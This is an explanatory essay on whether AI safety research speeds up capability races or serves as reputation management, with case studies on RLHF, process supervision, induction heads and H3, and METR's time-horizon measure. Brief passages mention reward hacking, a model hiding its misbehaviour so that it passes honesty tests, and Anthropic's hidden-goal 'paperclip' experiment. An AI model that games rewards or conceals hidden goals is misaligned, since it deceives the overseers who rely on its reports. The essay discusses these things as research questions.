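# How AI safety research can speed up capability races or serve as corporate reputation management

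## The two worries and the background they need

AI safety research is work whose stated aim is to reduce accidents, misuse or loss of control involving AI systems. Companies that build those systems do much of it, alongside universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Critics worry that some safety research speeds up the competition to build more powerful AI by making systems more useful or companies more willing to release them. They also worry that companies use safety research, and promises about safety, to gain a reputation for care that their conduct does not justify.

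Each worry has a familiar example. To make AI systems do what people intend, researchers developed a way to train them on human ratings, and companies used it to make chatbots they could sell. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Tech Trenches' critical piece *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts how the pledge won praise and how Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

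### What safety researchers do

Most AI safety research now concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write prose and code and, increasingly, to operate computers on their own. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that an automatic training process sets. Engineers don't choose these numbers individually, so they can't tell from the code alone what the model will do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the technical field back to an agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It included "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended.

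Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Paid workers judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. This method made chatbots saleable, and by 2023 it was already very common, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

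Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a network computes internally. Researchers record which parts become active on which inputs and test whether changing those parts changes the output. In CLIP, a system that matches images with text, they found a single unit that responded to people in Spider-Man costumes, sketches of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, such as writing a two-hundred-page proof. A model that learns only from people's ratings might learn to give answers that look right instead of answers that are right. One approach has a second model search for flaws in the first model's answer, so that a person only has to judge the flaws it reports.

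Capability evaluations test what a model can do, whether or not its developer wants it to. Evaluators check, for instance, whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon, and developers use the results when they decide on a release. The tests can miss things. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before first selling shares to the public, that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

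Safeguards against misuse include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of how customers use a model, and checks on who they are. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one of its newest models in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Filters also block harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on earlier models after complaints about this. Anthropic now claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor's.

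### Who does the work, and who pays for it

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, run their own safety teams. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws its collection of safety papers partly from Anthropic, Google Research and Meta. The collection also includes papers from university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

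The AI safety field is small. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source whose figures are rough, estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy and governance. That count covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses academics who study the same problems under another name. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to find the relevant ones. Just under 3% of the papers (2,874) dealt with safety alone, and another 609 combined safety with AI ethics. Of the 9,634 authors whose work fell wholly under safety, 1,233 had published more than one paper. The conference count leaves out research that companies release only on their own websites.

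Both counts may already be out of date for companies. In late November 2026, Anthropic said it had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were on the way, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Not all of them will do research, but this one company's transfer equals more than a sixth of the whole field's technical headcount a year earlier.

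The companies' share is clearest in citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared research on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities between 2020 and March 2025. The universities' 3,578 papers drew 78,858 citations. The companies' papers drew 119,845, about 60% of the combined total, and their lead was larger in research on safety and reliability. Citations measure attention, not whether a finding made anything safer, and the six universities are only part of academia. Still, a newcomer who reads the most-cited safety papers will mostly read work by firms that sell the systems under study.

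Money and computing power follow a similar pattern. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024, excluding what developers spend on their own teams. Universities cannot match the companies' computing power or access their data, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports signs that this already affects which safety questions researchers study. Some universities also take company money. In a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon lists research awards and joint centres with the University of Southern California and MIT among its contributions to safety.

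The share of their own computing power that the companies give to safety is harder to establish. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety, but the 5% is an assumption. For comparison, OpenAI pledged in 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to keeping superintelligent systems under control.

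### The competition in late 2026

A capability race is competition in which developers speed up, or cut precautions, for fear of falling behind. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News calls the largest initial public offering in history. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard from the following week, puts Anthropic and OpenAI almost level, with equal scores for their best models, annualised revenue of $81 billion against about $70 billion, and valuations of roughly $1.2 trillion each. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, thinks OpenAI is worse placed than that and faces a "down round", a sale of shares at a lower price than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its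 S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But a month later, on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pre-training of the next flagship (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, and called for federal law to bind everyone. He concedes that smaller-scale research, which continues in the meantime, will make up part of the delay. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. The leading companies are therefore asking for restraint while competing closely, and Anthropic's short delay is the only restraint so far.

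### Why a company's own research raises both questions

When a frontier developer studies safety, the same company sells the model, pays for the study and decides what the public gets to read. Anthropic is the easiest case to examine because a company that wants to sell shares has to disclose its risks. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. That obligation implies that the two can conflict. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that investors are paying for a race in which, by the company's own account, capability could outpace safety.

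Because the firm sells the model, its safety work has a commercial use. A team that gets a model to follow instructions reliably has also improved the product. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities, and that outsiders would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research even if they could see how a company uses its chips. The overlap grows as models take over the research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz reads the core of the company's business plan as using AI to build better AI. If that reading is right, any method that makes a model trustworthy enough to run experiments unattended will help the safety and product teams equally.

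A reputation for safety also attracts customers. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, credits Anthropic's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business, and Anthropic has warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results. Such a company benefits from reassuring findings, is hurt by alarming ones, and decides which to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that publicly available AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The decline leaves outsiders with less research to check, but it doesn't prove that anyone suppressed a safety result, since ordinary trade secrecy could explain it.

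Still, there are good reasons for the arrangement. Some questions need a strong model and the freedom to retrain it. Vox reported that in 2023 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was working on a version of Claude with an open goal, to be helpful, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether RLHF would remove the hidden goal. Few people outside the company could have tried that on an equally strong model. Anthropic goes further and argues that nobody can lead on safety without building advanced models, which is the step that worries people who fear a race. A firm whose brand would suffer from an accident also has a selfish motive to prevent one.

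### Two separate claims

The acceleration claim is that some safety research makes the race more dangerous by raising capabilities (what a system can do across tasks, whether or not it does what people want) or hastening releases. This can be true even if nobody acts in bad faith. The claim fails for a given piece of work if the gain was small, if ordinary product development would soon have produced it, or if the added safety outweighs it. Settling the matter requires measurements of models and some knowledge of how companies decide to release them.

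The reputation claim is that customers, staff, investors or regulators trust a company more than its conduct warrants because of its safety work or its statements about safety. This can happen even when the research never changes any model. The claim is false when the conduct matches the image, since a company that does careful work may fairly take credit for it. The evidence comes from comparing what a company said with what it later did.

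A piece of work can fit either description, both or neither. The examples in the table are illustrations, and real projects often fall between the cells.

| | Improves the company's public image | Does little for its public image |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises capabilities or hastens release** | A company trains a chatbot on human ratings, sells it, and advertises the training as a safety advance. | University researchers publish a technique for steering models, and developers use it to build better products without saying so. |
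| **Leaves capabilities and pace as they were** | A company promises to pause if its safeguards fall short, collects the praise, and later withdraws the promise. | An engineer repairs a filter that let questions about weapons through, and the company never mentions it. |

Someone looking for corporate hypocrisy would miss the university technique, because its inventors meant well and nobody boasted about it. Testing a model would not reveal the withdrawn promise. Projects can also change cells over time. For example, a steering technique that began as an academic exercise becomes publicity once a company puts it in an advertisement, though its effect on capabilities stays the same.

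## Capability externalities and differential progress

A capability externality is a gain in general AI capabilities that safety research produces as a side effect. For example, a university team might invent a steering technique to make models safer and later find it in commercial products. Economists use "externality" for a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. Here, those people are everyone who has to live with more powerful AI systems sooner. Whether the research does more harm than good depends on how much it also improves safety, so researchers pair the idea with differential progress, which is progress that improves safety more than it improves capabilities.

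### Where the two ideas come from

Differential progress is the older of the two ideas, and it began outside machine learning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, he wanted vaccines and antiviral drugs to arrive before biological weapons. He considered developments that help attackers and defenders equally to be usually neutral for security. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* extends the idea beyond technology to any progress that raises or lowers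 risk.

The principle of differential progress does not determine which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among those worth promoting early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence could help with other dangers. People who apply the principle to AI today usually want safety methods to come first.

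Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) brought the idea into machine learning in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. In their example, a researcher trying to raise a model's score on a safety metric might do so without changing its general abilities, or might raise both, because a smarter model does better at almost everything. They call the added general ability a capabilities externality. They don't claim that capabilities are bad in themselves. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more harm if someone directs it maliciously. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook summary, gives the example of a stronger language model, which produces fewer harmful answers but may also deceive people more skilfully.

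Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how a method changes both the safety score and an indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers can then check whether the method improved the balance between safety and capabilities. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general ability roughly unchanged. The underlying standard is that safety research should make systems safer than ordinary progress would have made them.

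Work on some safety goals predictably improves capabilities too. Training a model on people's preferences tends to make it more capable, because people prefer capable models; RLHF is the most disputed example. Truthfulness is another such goal. It combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Improving accuracy is capabilities work, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty.

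### Side effects and deliberate capabilities work

A capability externality is an unintended by-product of safety research. Some teams instead raise capabilities on purpose and defend the decision on safety grounds, which needs a different argument.

One defence is that researchers need stronger models to study the problems those models will cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can already be studied, and that the rest of the field will build stronger models without help from safety researchers. Another defence is that a well-meaning organisation should race ahead so that careless rivals don't get there first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably hold a large lead over the whole field, and they think the same resources might reduce more risk if spent on safety research. Anthropic follows a strategy of this sort, claiming that nobody can lead on safety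 without building advanced models. Critics have to dispute the strategy itself, because Anthropic intends its models to become more capable.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the project would still have met its goal without the capability gain. A team that builds a better detector for unusual inputs would still have its detector, so any extra accuracy was a side effect. A laboratory that trains a larger model to study it would not have that model, so its research required the gain. Many projects have mixed aims, and the answer then depends on which aim the team would have given up.

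### Counting in months

To illustrate the trade with invented numbers, suppose researchers need another 60 months to learn how to make very dangerous AI systems safe, and developers will build such systems in 48 months. The safety work will be 12 months late.

Suppose the needed safety work will take 60 months and dangerous systems will arrive in 48, leaving a gap of 12 months. Project A saves 2 months of safety work and brings the dangerous systems 0.5 months nearer. The safety work then finishes in 58 months and the systems arrive in 47.5, so the gap shrinks to 10.5 months. Project B saves 1 month of safety work but brings the systems 1.5 months nearer. The safety work then finishes in 59 months and the systems arrive in 46.5, so the gap grows to 12.5 months. In general, a project that saves *s* months of safety work and brings dangerous systems *c* months nearer shortens the gap by *s*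 − *c* months.

Project B looks better if other developers would soon have made the same capability gain. If they would have supplied 1.2 of its 1.5 months anyway, the project causes only 0.3 months of acceleration and has a net gain of 0.7. It breaks even if others would have supplied a third of the capability gain. But the same discount applies to the safety work, and if others would have done most of that too, Project B again has a small net loss.

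| | Safety work saved (months) | Capabilities brought nearer (months) | Net effect (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Project B | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Project B, if others would soon have made most of the capability gain | 1 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Project B, if others would also have done most of the safety work | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Much of the disagreement about particular projects is about the last two rows. Researchers often defend a project by arguing that product teams were about to find the same trick. That may be true, but the closer the work is to what product teams already do, the less credit it deserves for its safety benefit too.

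The calculation also shows that a good ratio of safety to capabilities isn't enough. A tiny project that saves 0.1 months and loses 0.01 has a ratio of ten to one, compared with four to one for Project A, but it does far less good.

*s* is harder to estimate, because safety work saves time only if developers use it. Developers may not use a method that makes their product slower or weaker, a penalty known as a safety tax, but a method that also improves the product will spread. A capability gain can therefore bring danger nearer and also be the reason anyone adopts the safer method. OpenAI researchers made this argument for process supervision.

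### Direct transfer: process supervision

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final answer. A model rewarded for right answers can learn to reach them through bad reasoning, which people are more likely to catch if they check the steps.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues ran the first careful test of process supervision, comparing it with outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics. Both methods led to similar rates of correct final answers, which gave little reason to worry that process supervision would speed up capabilities. It did reduce the number of right answers that rested on wrong reasoning.

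*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, much more human feedback and harder problems from the MATH benchmark. A version of GPT-4 wrote out solutions one step to a line. Paid workers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. After filtering, the researchers used about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to train a second model, the grader, to predict whether each step was correct. The grader's score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is right, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the steps. A solution with three steps at 90% each would score about 73%.

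The researchers had GPT-4 produce many solutions to each test problem, had each grader pick one, and counted how often the pick had the right final answer. The step-by-step grader's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both a grader trained only on final answers and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over the final-answer grader at about 8%. On recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the step-by-step grader scored 72.9%, the final-answer grader 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

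The two graders were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. The researchers then ran a smaller version in which the training solutions were the same and only the feedback differed. Process supervision did better again, at every amount of data. The results also suggest that the 2022 test found no difference because a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage appears as the process data grows.

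Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it, but cautioned that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics. Their experiment measured only capability, by counting correct answers. The claim that the method is safer rests on the argument that people can more easily follow reasoning whose steps they have approved. The researchers used process supervision to train only the model that graded solutions, not the one that wrote them, so they didn't test whether it makes a model's own reasoning more honest or easier to read.

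The capability gain did spread. In December 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* already treated the method as a way to get more performance out of existing models. OpenAI had released its 800,000 human marks to encourage alignment research, but such marks are expensive, and other researchers looked for ways to do without them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four later projects that generate such data automatically, using a sampling technique called Monte Carlo estimation. In the usual version, a program restarts a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it ends in the right answer, so nobody has to read the step. These projects kept the part of the method that raises test scores but dropped the human approval on which much of the safety argument depended. *Thinking Costs Tokens*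 (2026) still cites the finding to justify an automatic checker for arithmetic and sources in answers to financial questions.

The link to reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer, is weaker and consists of shared staff. In a talk on OpenAI's forum titled "Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision", Lightman presented process supervision as work he had done on the company's MathGen team. OpenAI's credits for o1, its first reasoning model, name 21 foundational contributors to the reasoning research. Four of them co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which has ten authors, and two more helped build its mathematical training data. In 2025 a three-person OpenAI team built an experimental model that earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the team's researchers told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math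 Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, that he belonged to MathGen.

These facts establish a shared team and shared staff, but not that OpenAI trained o1 with process supervision. People who were good at mathematical reasoning would probably have worked on reasoning models anyway. "Externality" is also a doubtful label here because, as the talk's title shows, better mathematics was one of the project's aims. Given the thought experiment above, it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have considered the work a success without it.

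### Borrowed insight: induction heads and H3

Safety researchers can also speed up capabilities without building anything, by explaining how a model works to people who then build a better one.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can pick up a pattern from the text they are given. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced much of this ability to components they called induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head makes "Dalloway" a more likely prediction.

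Transformers do this with attention, a mechanism that compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models, a rival design, keep a running summary of the text and need much less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) turned the induction-head finding into a test in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. A small model is given a string of symbols ending in a special marker that also appeared earlier, and it has to produce the symbol that followed the marker the first time. Attention scored 100%, two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%, and guessing would have scored 5%.

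The researchers concluded from this and a similar recall test that state space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare symbols across a text. They designed a new component, H3, with a part for each ability. It scored 100% on the induction test.

H3 also did better on ordinary English than existing state space designs. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Among models of about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), two existing state space designs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer. The team then built hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

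Fu and colleagues cite Olsson's work as the reason for their tests, so the borrowing is well documented. How much it contributed is less clear. They also credit an earlier technique, linear attention, as a loose inspiration. When they added two attention layers to the older design that had scored 6.8% on the induction test, that hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost level with the H3 hybrid. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore seems to come from mixing the two kinds of layer. The insight contributed most clearly to the version of H3 without attention, which closed most of the gap to transformers.

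This does not show that H3 hastened the strongest models. Its largest version was small even for its time, and the induction test is simple enough that designers of state space models might have found the same weakness on their own. Defenders of interpretability add that few new architectures hold up when scaled to very large models, so a case like H3 is weak evidence of harm. But a single insight that did hold up could matter a great deal. If an interpretability finding had a 1% chance of bringing dangerous capabilities 20 months nearer, it would bring them 0.2 months nearer on average, and a hundred findings that led nowhere would not rule out a chance that small. This uncertainty is one reason researchers disagree about whether to publish such work.

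### Measures that become targets

Evaluators build tests to find out how close AI systems are to having a dangerous ability. A good test also gives developers a clear task, a score and a ranking against their rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend benchmarks to safety researchers because a good benchmark makes a goal concrete and draws many people to work on it. A test for a dangerous ability can have the same effect, even if the evaluators don't want developers to pursue that ability.

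The MATH benchmark is a clear example. Its lead author in 2021 was Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the definition of capability externalities a year later. His team made it to measure how well models solve mathematical problems. OpenAI then used it to both train and test its graders. When the researchers needed more training problems, they moved 4,500 from the test set into the training set and kept 500 for testing. MATH measures a capability and was never presented as a safety test, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

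METR designed its time horizon measure with risk in mind. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the most advanced model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take expert programmers an hour and ten minutes. Companies now use the measure in their publications. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic described horizons as doubling roughly every four months and suggested that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks.

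A company can quote a measure without training towards it, so the claim that METR's horizon has shaped how developers train their models is an inference from their incentives. Those incentives would exist without METR, because customers already pay for systems that can work unattended for a long time. In terms of the calculation above, METR's share of any acceleration is probably small, while its warning reaches people outside the companies who would otherwise have no comparable figure.

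Chan and colleagues propose a new set of measures, including tests of how well models can do AI research. A company eager to automate its research could try to score highly on those tests too. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies share some of the measures only with auditors or government officials, to protect privacy and commercially sensitive information. This restriction would also make the figures less useful for publicity.

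### Automated safety research

Developers hope that AI systems will take over much of AI research, including safety research. If models could do years of safety work in months, the 60 months in the example above would shrink quickly, but the same systems can also work on capabilities.

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Safety and capabilities researchers do all four, so a company that builds an assistant to speed up safety work has built a general research tool. More capable systems may then find improvements that lead to still more capable systems, though shortages of computing power could slow this down.

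Chan and colleagues argue that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try a thousand ways to improve a model's coding, run the code, and keep what works. To make a model more honest in the same way, it would need a reliable test of honesty, and a model that hides its misbehaviour may pass. Safety research would then produce many apparent successes that people have to check by hand. An early result is consistent with this concern. AI systems have predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts, and this skill is most useful where a trustworthy benchmark exists.

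How much this matters depends on how much more automation speeds up capabilities than safety work. In the earlier example, safety needs 60 months and dangerous systems arrive in 48. If automation doubles the speed of both, they take 30 and 24 months, and the delay falls from 12 months to 6. If it doubles the speed of safety work but triples that of capabilities, they take 30 and 16 months, and the delay grows to 14. With safety work twice as fast, capabilities would have to speed up about 2.7 times before automation made the delay worse. Even if doubling both speeds shortens the delay, governments and other institutions would have 24 months to prepare instead of 48. Chan and colleagues stress that such institutions may not speed up along with the research.

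Automation could also help with oversight. Models leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. If AI takes over routine coding, researchers could use the time saved to check its results, though Chan and colleagues note that they might spend it on capabilities instead.

The claim that safety will lag has a plausible mechanism but is still a hypothesis. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams more or less than that of other teams. They recommend that companies find out, most simply by surveying their staff and testing models on both kinds of research. Randomised trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, would give better evidence but require more resources.

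### Safety research with little or no spillover

Some safety work appears to leave capabilities almost unchanged. The main example in Hendrycks and Mazeika is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike a model's training data so that the model can stop or call for a person. They compared accuracy and anomaly detection across models that classify ImageNet photographs. Among ordinary models the two rise together, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a better classifier. But they also found that detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy.

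*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites several methods that made models much more robust "without necessarily increasing general upstream capabilities", which leaves open whether some of them did increase capabilities. It also found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a good safety score doesn't establish that a method improves safety without increasing capabilities. A single study that finds no capability gain isn't conclusive either. The 2022 study of process supervision found no gain in correct answers, but a larger study found one a year later.

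Measurements of this kind compare a model before and after someone applies a method, so they can detect direct transfer. They would have missed the effect of the work on induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues explained existing models and did not try to improve one. The link between that work and H3 came to light only because H3's designers cited the research they had used, and a company that keeps its designs secret has no reason to do the same.

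## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the most disputed case

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017 as safety research, partly to give AI systems goals that programmers can't write down. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which became hugely successful. Critics say the method sped up the capability race. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, guesses that his work on RLHF and his early work on language models together brought powerful AI nearer by a few days.

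### How the method works

Most people can say which of two answers is more helpful, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used such judgements to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to copy good answers that paid workers had written to about 13,000 prompts. This step, which researchers call imitation learning or supervised fine-tuning, did not use reinforcement learning.

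Workers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a number. If answer A scores *r*(A) and answer B scores *r*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

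If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the worker will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the reward model gave to the worker's actual choice. For a prediction of 73%, the loss is 0.31 if the worker agrees and 1.31 if the worker disagrees, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

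In the last stage the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. But the reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, and some bad answers will score well. OpenAI therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the imitation model. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training maximises the average of

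*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the imitation model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, an answer scores 1.5, and the model in training is ten times as likely as the imitation model to give it. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 and the net score is 1.27. OpenAI's final version also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text well, so that it would not lose older skills.

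### What the experiments found

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. After 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots that learned from the task's true score. The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong-playing agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

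The researchers hoped to address the worry that AI systems pursue the wrong objectives. They also wanted to make reinforcement learning practical for tasks nobody can score. Because usefulness was one of their aims from the beginning, only part of what followed was a side effect.

InstructGPT showed how useful the method could be. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. In tasks such as summarisation, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

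The gains in harmlessness were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without that instruction, and InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. During training, OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm.

The method also needed little computing power, with the two training stages for the largest InstructGPT using less than 2% of what went into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. The training weakened some skills, including reading comprehension and translation, although the extra reward for predicting ordinary text repaired most of the damage. These losses are a safety tax, which OpenAI wanted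 to keep low.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that the alignment tax depends on model size. After RLHF, small models did worse on standard language tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it did. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming of models that had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues saw little reason to deploy a model without RLHF. They also found a conflict between training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness, since models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained to be harmless as well.

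### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) recounts how RLHF moved from a safety project into products. In 2015, Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human ratings would be too expensive. Experiments with robots and Atari games suggested otherwise. In 2018, his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply the method to language models. Christiano later took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members then began putting it into production, which led to InstructGPT.

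OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website in November 2022. In the same week, it offered developers text-davinci-003, a model trained with RLHF. OpenAI had trained the previous version, text-davinci-002, to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest.

Developers have since found ways to simplify or replace parts of the method. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three techniques that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. One of them, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reasoning models can also learn without human ratings from problems whose answers a program can check, for example by running tests on code. Companies keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of a leading model's training in 2026 still depends on human ratings.

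### Would imitation have worked nearly as well?

Christiano argues that RLHF research did little harm and some good because imitation learning worked nearly as well, others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers account for a small part of AI progress, and later alignment methods build on the work. The AI safety company Conjecture replied in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that people who advance AI capabilities for the sake of safety need an overwhelming case, because money and prestige already favour such work.

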